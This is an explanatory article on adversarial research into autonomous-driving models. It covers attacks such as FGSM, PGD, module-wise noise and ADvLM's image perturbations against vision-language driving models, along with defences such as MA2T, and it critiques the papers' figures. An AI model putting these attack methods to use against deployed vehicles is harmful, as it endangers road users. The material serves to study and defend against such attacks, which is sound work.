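# Aishan Liu's adversarial research on end-to-end and vision-language autonomous driving

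## The researchers, the driving models and the attacks

Adversarial research on autonomous driving studies how the neural networks that plan a car's path fail when someone deliberately disturbs their input, and how engineers can train them to resist it. The disturbance is usually a pattern of small changes to the camera image, computed to make the network err while a person would notice little or nothing. Aishan Liu, an associate professor at Beihang University in Beijing who works on AI safety and security, has published both attacks and defences. Liu's stated aim is to narrow the gap between machine and human learning and to build learning systems that are trustworthy as well as intelligent.

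Three papers make up the core of the driving work. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MA2T, a method for training driving models to withstand adversarial noise. Tianyuan Zhang and Lu Wang contributed equally to that paper, and Aishan Liu is its corresponding author. Zhang is also first author of ADvLM, an attack on driving models that use language, and Wang is first author of CAD, which attacks such models without access to their internals. Xianglong Liu is a co-author of all three papers, according to the *Aishan Liu* entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography. Zhang has been a doctoral student at Beihang since September 2023, supervised by Xianglong Liu and Aishan Liu, according to Zhang's homepage. An earlier workshop paper by Wang and Zhang, also from 2024, attacked end-to-end driving with noise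 inserted module by module, and MA2T uses the same kind of noise for training.

### From camera frame to planned path

Most driving software in industry runs a separate model for each task, such as detecting vehicles or forecasting their movement. An end-to-end driving model combines these tasks in one network that is trained as a whole. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known example, UniAD (Unified Autonomous Driving), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. The review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats UniAD as a conceptual turning point because its designers chose and arranged every earlier task to support the final plan.

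UniAD first combines the frames from the cameras around the car into a single grid of features, laid out like a map seen from above and called the bird's-eye view. Its later modules draw on this grid through "queries", which are learned vectors that each gather information about one thing, such as a vehicle.

The tracking module detects the cyclist and follows them from frame to frame. It also carries a query for the car itself. The mapping module identifies lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area. The motion module uses both outputs to forecast several possible paths for the cyclist and every other road user. It forecasts these paths jointly because each road user's actions affect the others. The occupancy module forecasts which grid cells will be occupied at each future moment, and by which road user. Finally, the planner combines the car's query with a command (turn left, turn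 right or keep forward) to produce a series of waypoints. An optimisation step then moves the path away from cells that the occupancy module has marked as occupied.

That last step relies on the same camera images as everything before it, so it is not an independent safety check. If noise in the image causes the tracking module to lose the cyclist, the motion and occupancy modules may have no cyclist to forecast, and the optimisation step may not steer the planned path around them. Joint training requires gradients (measures of how much an output shifts when an input shifts slightly) to run back through the whole chain. Someone who has the model's parameters can follow the same gradients from the planned path to individual pixels.

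VAD (Vectorized Autonomous Driving; Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces UniAD's dense grids of map and occupancy with vectors. It represents lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lines of points, and the expected movement of each road user as a set of arrows. A query for the car gathers information from the road users and then from the map, and a small network turns the result into a path. During training only, three penalties discourage paths that get too close to another road user or the edge of the road, or head against the direction of the lane. The collision penalty is zero beyond a safe distance and grows as the gap shrinks below it. The safe distance is longer ahead and behind than to the sides. VAD has no counterpart to UniAD's final step, which pushes the path away from occupied cells. This is part of why VAD runs faster, at 4.5 frames a second for the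 base version and 16.8 for the light one, against 1.8 for UniAD.

### Driving models that use language

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) adapts such models to driving through linked questions. Its dataset has an average of 91 questions and answers for each of 4,871 frames from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, plus more generated in the driving simulator CARLA. Questions about perception (which objects matter here?) lead to questions about prediction (what might they do?) and then about planning (what could the car safely do?). The baseline model receives its earlier answers as text context for later questions. It then summarises them as a behaviour, described by one of five levels of speed and one of five of steering, and can turn that behaviour into a path. A wrong answer about a pedestrian can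 therefore make later answers wrong, even if those questions would have been easy on their own.

Dolphins is closer to an assistant than to a driver, and Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) present it in *Dolphins* as a complement to a driving system. They built it on OpenFlamingo, an open general-purpose VLM, and trained it to describe what a car is doing in a video, explain why, and hold a conversation about the risks. It also takes the car's recent control signals and predicts its speed and turning angle for the next second.

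LMDrive, a system by Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023), outputs control signals to drive a car in the CARLA simulator. Its language model receives an instruction, such as to turn at the next junction, along with features from four cameras and a laser scanner (LiDAR). The training data include misleading instructions, such as a lane change on a single-lane road, so that the model learns not to obey them. An attack on the camera images alone leaves the LiDAR data intact, which matters when comparing LMDrive with camera-only models.

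These systems date from 2023, and most newer work concerns vision-language-action models, which join perception, reasoning and control in one network. Guo and Su (2026) report in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* that a control loop has roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds per cycle but generating text takes 500 to 2,000, so many recent designs use language only in training or only in difficult scenes. The newer models often drive well but follow instructions poorly. In *Language2Drive*, You, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave them two opposite, feasible instructions in the same simulated scene, and for 93.2% of successful runs, the model failed under the other instruction.

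### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to make a model err. Zhang and colleagues use the standard definition:

$$f_\theta(x^{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x^{adv} \rVert_p < \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{adv}$ the altered one, $y$ the correct output and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and $p$ determines which norm measures it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value.

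The definition comes from image classification, where a label is either right or wrong. A planned path almost never matches the recorded human path exactly, so the inequality holds for a planner even without an attack. In practice, attackers of driving models make the loss, which measures the model's error, as large as they can within the budget.

With a budget of 8, an attacker can change a pixel value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108 in an ordinary image, where values run from 0 to 255. A value of 250 can fall to 242 but rise only to 255, because, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, the result must still be a valid image. Each change is at most about 3% of the range, but the attacker may change every pixel of every frame. A budget of 0.2 would be invisible on this scale, but for an image rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it equals 51 of the 255 levels.

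The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), spends the whole budget in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss $J$. FGSM changes every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction, regardless of how strongly the value affects the loss. If $\epsilon$ is 8 and the gradient signs are plus, minus and plus, the values 100, 180 and 250 become 108, 172 and 255, because pixel values are capped at 255.

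According to the paper, such small changes matter because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. If a score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$, adding $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(w)$ to $x$ raises the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which grows with the number of pixels. A million values with weights of average size 0.001, each moved by 8, shift the score by 8,000, although each value contributes only 0.008 on average. In one of the paper's tests, an image classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

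Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(y, f_\theta(x_k)))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, $L$ is again the loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any value outside the budget back within it. With steps of 2, the value 100 goes to 102, and then the attacker recomputes the gradient. If the harmful direction has changed, the next step lowers the value again. FGSM cannot make such corrections because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and uses the whole budget in a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an earlier iterative version of this attack and notes that it outperformed the single step. FGSM alone is therefore a rather weak test of a defence.

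### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD in this form are white-box attacks, which means the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A carmaker testing its own software has this access, but an outsider usually does not.

In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the model's parameters and gradients. The attacker can query the model many times and estimate the gradient from how its outputs change, or use a transfer attack, which computes the noise on a substitute model and applies it to the target in the hope that both fail in similar ways. Transfer attacks tend to work better the more the two models have in common, so readers can't tell much about an attack's difficulty from the label "black-box" alone. In MA2T's tests, the black-box attacker still knows the target's architecture. Models that use language may be exposed to transfer attacks through their image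 encoders. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, identify the encoder as the main entry point for visual noise and report that developers typically take it from a pretrained model and change it little or not at all. If the pretrained encoder is public, an attacker can get a near copy of the one in the target.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training process. Its usual formula, which Zhang and colleagues also start from, has two nested parts:

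$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\lVert x_i^{adv} - x_i \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i^{adv})\big)$$

For each of the $N$ training examples, the inner maximisation searches for the most damaging change within the budget. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters so that the model performs as well as possible on the changed inputs. The two steps alternate throughout training, so each new attack is computed against the current model.

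Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate the worst case. A model trained this way may still fail against a stronger search, a larger budget or a different kind of change. Training also takes more compute, since five steps of PGD add roughly five more passes through the network to every update. The formula also doesn't specify which loss to use as $L$ for a model like UniAD, whose modules each have their own loss, and this is the problem MA2T starts from.

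### Path errors and crashes

The simplest way to measure an attack on a driving model is an open-loop test. Researchers feed the model recorded camera frames, with or without noise, and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. The usual measure, the average L2 error, is the mean distance between the two paths over the next three seconds. The model's decisions don't affect the next frame, because it comes from the recording. According to the review *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), UniAD's original evaluation was open-loop, with no closed-loop demonstration.

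In a closed-loop test, the model drives and its decisions affect what it encounters next. Researchers mostly run these tests in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator, which includes towns, buildings and vehicles and has adjustable sensors and environmental conditions.

A large error in an open-loop test need not mean a crash. A car that brakes a little earlier than the human driver did might end up 1.5 metres behind the recorded position, and its passengers would notice nothing. Being 1.5 metres off to the side gives the same L2 error but would put most cars over the lane line, perhaps into a cyclist. The human path is also only one of several acceptable ones. A car normally drives only the first part of each plan before a new plan replaces it, so it may never reach the waypoint three seconds ahead where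 the error is largest.

Jiang and colleagues' results on nuScenes, without any attack, show how much the two measures can diverge. The collision rate here is also an open-loop figure, calculated by checking planned paths against recorded traffic.

| Model | Path error at 1 s | Collision rate at 1 s | Average path error | Average collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 0.48 m | 0.05% | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
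| VAD-Tiny | 0.46 m | 0.21% | 0.78 m | 0.38% |
| VAD-Base | 0.41 m | 0.07% | 0.72 m | 0.22% |

VAD-Tiny, the light version of VAD, stays closer to the human path than UniAD does, but its plans collide more often. At one second, the two models' path errors are almost equal, while VAD-Tiny's collision rate is four times as high.

Open-loop tests can also understate the danger. Shao and colleagues object that these tests leave out cumulative errors. A car that drifts slightly left receives its next frame from that position, where its training data may be thin, and can drift further. If an attacker disturbs every frame in a similar way, replanning may not help, because each new plan can repeat the last one's mistake. An open-loop test puts the car back on the human driver's path before every frame, so these errors cannot accumulate.

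## Training an end-to-end driving model to resist adversarial noise

### Noise between the modules

Most attacks on driving models change only the camera images. In *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also changed the signals that UniAD's modules pass to one another. They added noise at five points: the images, the tracking module's features for other road users, the map features, and two outputs of the motion module (other road users' movement and the car's own intention). They did not add noise to the occupancy map because UniAD uses it only in the final step, which moves the path away from occupied cells, and no gradient runs back through that step.

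The attack works much like PGD. It starts with random noise at all five points, runs the whole model to get a planned path, and then updates all the noise together to raise the sum of the modules' losses minus a penalty for large noise. After ten rounds on nuScenes recordings, UniAD's average path error rose from 1.09 m to 5.37 m and its open-loop collision rate from 0.32% to 4.33%.

An attack on the images alone, with a budget of 8, reached 2.90 m and 2.27%. It cut UniAD's tracking score from 0.367 to 0.008, which left little for the module-wise attack to gain there. Most of the module-wise attack's extra damage seems to come in later modules. The error in forecasts of other vehicles' movement was 1.42 m under the image attack and 2.99 m under the module-wise one.

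The two attackers need very different access, though. One has to alter the camera images, while the other has to write into the memory of the car's computer as the model runs, and someone who can do that could overwrite the planned path directly. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attacks on end-to-end models, including this one, for assuming white-box access that is often unrealistic. The module-wise attack is more convincing as a way to find a model's weak points or, as in MA2T, to generate hard training examples.

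### What MA2T trains on

Zhang and colleagues keep the strong assumption that a white-box attacker can inject noise into any module. Their black-box attacker can only use transfer attacks on the images.

For each training example, MA2T searches for the most damaging noise at all the modules' inputs at once:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon} L_{total}\big(y, f^{adv}_\theta(x, \delta)\big), \qquad L_{total} = \sum_j L_j$$

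Here $\delta$ is the noise at every input taken together, $f^{adv}_\theta$ is the model with that noise injected, and $L_j$ is the loss of module $j$.

Zhang and colleagues compared noise designed to increase the total loss with two alternatives. One was the simpler method of designing each module's noise to increase that module's own loss, and the other designed all the noise to increase the planning loss. Training with noise based on the total loss reduced UniAD's planning error the most. A weakness of the simpler method is that noise designed only to disrupt the map might shift a lane divider on the far side of the road, and the model would learn to resist a change that makes no difference to the plan.

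In training, they limited the image noise to 0.8 and the noise at UniAD's other four points to 0.1. In most tests the limit was 0.2, which they describe as common practice on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The usual limits on ImageNet are 4 or 8 levels out of 255, or about 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it's unclear what scale the 0.2 refers to and how visible the noise would be. Two other limits were probably swapped. The paper gives 240 for the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and 288,000 for the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), but changing 1,600 × 900 values by 0.2 each gives 288,000 under ℓ1 and 240 under ℓ2.

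MA2T starts from a model that can already drive, because adversarial training is slow. One epoch (a full pass through the training data) takes a day for UniAD on eight A800 GPUs. UniAD's error under an ℓ∞-bounded PGD attack fell from 2.43 m to 2.11 m after one epoch, 2.07 m after two and 1.72 m after three. Two more epochs only reduced it to 1.68 m, so Zhang and colleagues settled on three for UniAD; they trained VAD for ten.

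### The loss weights

Every 100 batches, MA2T also adjusts how much each module's loss counts towards the total. It starts with the ratio of the module's last two losses:

$$R_j^t = \frac{L_j^{t-1}}{L_j^{t-2}}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the loss is falling. MA2T then compares each ratio with the mean $\bar R^t$ over all $N$ modules, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_{R^t}$, and turns the results into weights that average 1:

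$$\gamma_j^t = \exp\!\left(\frac{R_j^t - \bar R^t}{\sigma_{R^t}}\right), \qquad \alpha_j^t = \frac{N \gamma_j^t}{\sum_k \gamma_k^t}$$

Finally, it mixes these with the old weights:

$$W_j^{t+1} = r\,W_j^t + (1-r)\,\alpha_j^t$$

This gives more weight to modules whose losses are falling slowly, so that modules that learn quickly don't dominate. Zhang and colleagues set $r$ to 0.2, so each update keeps only a fifth of the old weight.

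Suppose three modules have ratios of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, and each starts with a weight of 1. The mean ratio is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.041, so the exponents are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the values of $\gamma$ are 0.29, 1 and 3.40. Scaling these values to average 1 gives 0.19, 0.64 and 2.17. The last column below repeats the calculation without dividing by $\sigma_{R^t}$.

| Loss ratio | New weight, formula as printed | New weight, no division by σ |
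| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.94 | 1.04 |

Zhang and colleagues report weights from UniAD's training of 1.023 for planning, 1.009 for tracking and 0.981 for the map. The printed formula can't produce weights this close to 1. It divides by the standard deviation, so the spread is always the same, however small the differences between the ratios. Ratios of 0.998, 0.999 and 1.000, for example, would give exactly the weights in the middle column. All five of UniAD's weights could stay within 2 or 3% of 1 only if the exponents lay within 0.1 of each other, which is impossible when their standard deviation is 1.

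The most likely explanation is that the code leaves out the division or does something else that the paper doesn't describe. Implementing the formula as printed gives a different training method, in which one module can count more than five times as much as another after a single update.

If the reported weights are right, the total loss was almost a plain sum, so the weights should hardly have mattered. Yet when Zhang and colleagues removed the weight update, UniAD's error rose from 1.23 m to 1.31 m. The 1.23 m is also odd, because their main result for the same attack and training settings is 1.72 m. That unexplained gap of 0.49 m is about six times the 0.08 m benefit they attribute to the weights.

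### Results on recorded drives

The main tests used nuScenes and compared MA2T with four ordinary adversarial training methods, one based on FGSM and three on PGD. The table gives average path errors in metres. "Best other" is the lowest error among those four methods. MI-FGSM is a multi-step FGSM with momentum, and AutoAttack is a suite of attacks.

| Attack | UniAD, undefended | UniAD, best other | UniAD, MA2T | VAD, undefended | VAD, best other | VAD, MA2T |
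| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.47 | 2.06 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ℓ1 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 2.43 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

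For UniAD, MA2T clearly helps against the strong attacks. All four of the other defences beat it under FGSM, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that it "consistently" outperforms them. This matters less because FGSM is a weak test and the same four defences do badly under AutoAttack. One of them, trained with ℓ1 noise, scores 2.68 m under AutoAttack, which is worse than having no defence.

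The training adds 0.20 m of average path error on undisturbed images and removes 0.71 m under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget. By that measure alone, it helps only if an attacker disturbs more than about a fifth of all frames. But the average is a poor guide here, because an attacker can pick the moment, and an extra 20 cm on every drive may do no harm while one large error could kill someone. Collision rates would help to settle whether the training is worthwhile, but the paper measures planning only by path error, unlike the workshop paper.

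The evidence that MA2T helps VAD is much weaker. MA2T improves on the undefended model by only 0.02 to 0.11 m, and it compares well with the other defences mainly because they make VAD perform worse than with no defence under five of the six attacks. The text nevertheless claims reductions of 0.64 m for UniAD and 0.58 m for VAD. The UniAD figure matches only one comparison, between MA2T and the average of the other defences under AutoAttack, and nothing in the table gives the VAD figure.

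The PGD attack on VAD may also have been weaker than it should have been. Five-step PGD did less damage to the undefended model (0.93 m) than one-step FGSM (0.96 m), although extra steps should make an attack stronger. For some of their PGD tests, Zhang and colleagues give a step size of one fifth of the perturbation budget. With five such steps, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction, so PGD may not have used its full budget.

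VAD with MA2T unexpectedly has a lower error under FGSM (0.94 m) and PGD (0.89 m) than on clean images (1.08 m). The transfer attack results suggest that the clean figure may be wrong. With each of the four other defences, VAD's error under noise computed on UniAD is within 0.01 m of its clean error. With MA2T, the error under this noise is 0.72 m. If MA2T followed the same pattern, its clean error would also be about 0.72 m, and the defence would have barely increased VAD's error on clean images. Based on the paper's figures, the increase could be 0.35 m or close to zero.

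MA2T's transfer results are better for UniAD than for VAD. On UniAD, it reduced the error from 1.93 to 1.61 m when the noise came from another undefended UniAD model, and from 2.12 to 1.61 m when the noise came from VAD. On VAD, when the noise came from a model with ordinary adversarial training, the error was slightly higher with MA2T (1.23 m) than with no defence (1.21 m), although the paper's text reports a reduction of 0.1 m for this case.

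### Attacks inside the model

Zhang and colleagues also tested MA2T against noise inside the model, limited to 0.2 at each module. The most damaging attack used all of this noise to increase the planning loss. It raised the undefended UniAD's error to 5.97 m, which MA2T reduced to 2.48 m. When the noise was used to increase the total loss, as in training, MA2T reduced the error from 2.59 to 1.75 m. MA2T also reduced VAD's error, from 1.95 to 1.59 m in the first case and from 1.63 to 1.09 m in the second.

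A model should improve against the noise it trained on, so the planning attack, which has a different target, is the better evidence. Under that attack, the defended UniAD's error is still more than twice the undefended model's error on clean images. All of these attacks also need access to internal signals that an outsider is unlikely to have.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise between modules helps a model that faces only disturbed images. They removed the noise from one point at a time during training, then attacked UniAD with PGD. With noise everywhere, the error was 1.72 m. It rose to 2.17 m without image noise, 2.13 m without noise between motion and planning, and 2.11 m without noise between tracking and motion. The other two points mattered less. The internal noise therefore seems useful in training, even if nobody ever attacks a car by adding noise between its modules. Drawing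 on a separate set of 20 runs per setting, the researchers call the link between tracking and motion the most important one to keep, but the errors above don't support that.

In another test, the researchers froze one module's parameters during training. Freezing the tracking module made little difference and may even have helped, while freezing the planner made the results much worse. Perhaps the later modules do most of the learning, because only they can adapt to noise that enters after the tracking module.

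### Driving in CARLA

Zhang and colleagues connected both models to the CARLA simulator to test whether any of these results carry over to driving. They computed a single noise pattern from images collected in the simulator and added it to the camera images as the car drove. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision or traffic offence.

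| | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | MA2T, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD, driving score | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| UniAD, emergency braking | 14.54% | 7.27% | 27.41% |
| VAD, driving score | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |
| VAD, emergency braking | 14.54% | 0.00% | 11.8% |

UniAD lost only 1.5 points under this attack, so a defence had little to restore. Its success rate for emergency braking was supposedly 27.41% with both the attack and MA2T, almost twice the rate with neither. The same figure appears in the next column, for traffic signs, which suggests a copying error.

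VAD lost 12 points under attack, and MA2T recovered about 81% of that loss according to the table. But the text gives VAD's defended score as 26.87, which would be a recovery of about 10%. The paper's claim that MA2T nearly restores the original performance holds only if the table is correct. The paper also gives no score for a defended model driving without an attack, so the defence's effect on normal driving is unknown.

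Zhang and colleagues posted the paper on 11 September 2024 and had not posted a new version by March 2026. In February 2026, dblp still listed it only as a preprint. The formula, the 0.58 m figure and the two VAD scores therefore remain uncorrected.

### Training one module, or detecting the attack

If the later modules do most of the learning, it might be enough to train only those. In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, Dinashi (2026) tried this on a simpler system in CARLA. One network finds the lane, and a second uses the lane and the camera image to choose a steering angle. White-box attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane network needed much larger perturbation budgets to do comparable harm. Random noise of the same size barely affected steering,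 so the harm came from the noise's direction rather than its strength.

Dinashi then adversarially trained only the steering network, and the car drove more safely under attack. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found when they froze the planner. Training only UniAD's planner would also take much less computation than retraining the whole model. But lane keeping doesn't require forecasts of other road users, and the steering network takes the camera image as direct input, which UniAD's planner does not. It is therefore still unknown whether training the planner alone would protect UniAD.

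Another option is to leave the driving model unchanged and watch for attacks, which avoids the loss of clean accuracy. Sahu and colleagues first measured the effect of attacks in CARLA on Transfuser and Interfuser, two models that use both LiDAR and cameras. They disturbed only the cameras and did not use the models' parameters. Simulated blur, of the kind that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74.24 to 1.47 when applied to every frame. Blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still cut Transfuser's score to 36.

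Their weaker attacks gave erratic results. Ghost objects with a budget of 4 reduced Transfuser's score to 23.4 when they appeared in every frame, but to 1.1 when they appeared in every fourth frame. Interfuser scored 100 under some settings of simulated electromagnetic interference but lower with no attack, because it ran out of time on that drive. All the tests used one route of 1,130 m, where a single collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so chance strongly affects the results. The collapse under constant blur is too big to be chance, but the small differences between settings mean little. The same caution applies to UniAD's 1.5 points.

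Sahu and colleagues' detector, AD2, compares the overlapping views of three cameras, and each set of images with the previous set, to label the images as clean or as one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each. However, they trained it on the same three attacks and assume that the attacker doesn't know about it. Another method they tried, which learns only what clean images look like, partly separated the blurred images from clean ones but not the other two kinds. An unfamiliar and subtle attack might therefore go undetected.

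AD2 raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%. At 20 frames a second, that would mean two false alarms a minute.

Other methods detect attacks without needing examples of them. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes comparing the outputs of different perception models, such as one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines, and treating disagreement as a warning. *AdROD* (2026) also tries to recover objects missed because of an attack. In an outdoor test, a car-mounted camera approached a stop sign with an adversarial patch, starting 20 m away. AdROD added only about 3% to the computing load until the patch began to take effect, then ran additional detectors to find the sign again.

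AD2 can detect an attack but not respond to it. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could then switch to a backup controller that parks it safely, but they leave this to future work. With such a controller, an attacker could stop the car just by triggering the detector.

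## An attack on vision-language driving models across wordings and camera frames

UniAD receives its route as one of three fixed commands, whereas a driving VLM receives instructions and questions in words. People can phrase the same request differently, such as "Turn left at the intersection" and "turn left ahead", and noise that misleads a model under one wording may have little effect under another. The camera image also changes as the car moves, so noise computed for one frame may fail on the next. *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ADvLM, an attack designed to overcome both problems with a single noise pattern.

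Their attacker can change only the images, not the text, and adds the same noise to every frame of a sequence. They argue that an outsider can interfere with camera input more easily than with the data inside a language module. They test ADvLM as both a white-box and a transfer attack.

*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 version of the paper in the journal *Machine Intelligence Research*. That version may correct some of the errors in the November 2024 preprint, which reported the following results.

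### How ADvLM computes its noise

In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \sum_{v \in \tilde{V}} \; \sum_{t \in \tilde{T}} \log p\big(y^* \mid v + \delta,\, t\big)$$

Here $\tilde{V}$ is a set of frames, $\tilde{T}$ is a set of wordings with the same meaning, and $y^*$ is the wrong response the attacker wants. The tests only measure how much worse the model's answers get, not how often it gives $y^*$. Zhang and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work, so their results are evidence that ADvLM can disrupt a model, but not that it can make the model give a chosen response.

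To get the wordings, they ask GPT-4V, a general-purpose VLM from OpenAI, to rephrase each prompt $t$. They give each new version $t_i$ a penalty and keep the versions with the lowest:

$$B(t, t_i) = SE(t_i) + \beta\, D(t, t_i), \qquad D(t, t_i) = 1 - \cos\big(\Phi(t), \Phi(t_i)\big)$$

$SE$ is semantic entropy, which is high when a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The measure comes from research on false statements by language models. $\Phi$ converts a sentence into a vector based on its words, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

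The stated aim is a varied set of phrasings with the same meaning, but the printed formula seems to penalize variety. $D$ is 0 for an exact copy and grows as the wording differs more from the original. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and two versions both have a semantic entropy of 0.1. A near copy with a cosine similarity of 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.15, while a freer version with a similarity of 0.70 gets 0.40, so the formula favors the near copy. A minus sign before $\beta$ would fix this. The text describes $D$ as a measure of similarity, so the error may be in the formula but not in the code.

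ADvLM selects frames using the model's attention maps, which show the parts of each image that the model weights most heavily. It starts with the first frame of the sequence, then repeatedly adds the remaining frame whose attention map differs most from the average map of those already chosen, until it has the desired number. The idea is that noise effective on a few very different frames should also work on the frames between them.

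The final loss combines two parts:

$$L_{attack} = (1 - \lambda)\, L_{image} + \lambda\, L_{scene}$$

$L_{image}$ measures how well the noise works under artificial changes to the viewpoint of the input images, and $L_{scene}$ measures how well it works on the chosen frames. Both sum the results over all the wordings. With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the viewpoint changes count slightly more than the chosen frames.

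ADvLM lowers this loss in 50 small steps with a perturbation budget of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget is about 25 of the 255 levels, or about three times the common budget of 8. Larger budgets and more steps made little difference.

### Results with full access to the model

The tests of DriveLM and Dolphins were open-loop and used the Final Score, which combines several ratings of the model's answers. LMDrive drove in CARLA, where its infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each offence. In the table below, a stronger attack lowers the values in the first three rows and raises those in the other four.

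| | No attack | PGD | ADvLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DriveLM, Final Score | 56.55 | 42.49 | 39.58 |
| Dolphins, Final Score | 42.63 | 33.60 | 32.99 |
| LMDrive, infraction score | 0.787 | 0.608 | 0.599 |
| LMDrive, collisions with vehicles | 0.832 | 1.454 | 2.954 |
| LMDrive, collisions with fixed objects | 1.989 | 5.704 | 6.869 |
| LMDrive, red lights run | 0.654 | 1.321 | 1.473 |
| LMDrive, driving off the road | 1.437 | 5.203 | 5.188 |

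DriveLM's score fell by 16.97 points, or 30% of its original value, though the paper reports this as a fall of 16.97%. Dolphins' score fell by 9.64 points, or 23%. The 23.88% that the paper reports for LMDrive's infraction score, however, is a relative change.

Ordinary PGD alone causes most of this damage. ADvLM lowers DriveLM's score by a further 2.9 points and Dolphins' by 0.6. Two other attacks in the comparison, AttackVLM and AnyAttack, lower DriveLM's score by only 2.5 and 1.9 points. They are weak baselines here because their designers meant them for black-box use, and their results are identical in the paper's white-box and black-box tables.

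ADvLM's lead over PGD on DriveLM may also depend on very few answers. The model's accuracy, which makes up a fifth of the Final Score, was 71.43% with no attack, 73.81% under FGSM, 61.90% under PGD and 52.38% under ADvLM. These percentages match 30, 31, 26 and 22 correct answers out of 42. If the test had 42 questions scored for accuracy, PGD and ADvLM differ by four answers, which contribute 1.9 points to ADvLM's lead.

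PGD lowered the language score, which rates how well DriveLM's answers are written, more than ADvLM did. Zhang and colleagues count this in ADvLM's favour, because a driver may be slower to distrust a wrong answer that reads well. That's plausible, but they didn't test it on drivers. They also report a second version of the Final Score that gives less weight to language, which widens ADvLM's lead from 2.9 to 3.9 points.

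The CARLA results are averages over five runs. LMDrive hit other vehicles about twice as often under ADvLM as under PGD, and in one run it veered into a petrol station. Yet the two infraction scores are almost the same, and the car left the road slightly more often under PGD. Without the spread between runs, it's hard to tell how much of the difference in collisions is chance. The table also leaves out how much of the route the car completed. If the collision figures are rates per kilometre, as on CARLA's public leaderboard, a car that gets stuck early could have a high rate after only a few crashes. The results do indicate that both attacks make LMDrive drive much worse, even though neither changes its LiDAR data.

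### More wordings, weaker attack

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rewording by giving DriveLM three and then five equivalent versions of each prompt and averaging the scores. This table shows how many points each attack took off the Final Score.

| Wordings per prompt | AttackVLM | PGD | ADvLM |
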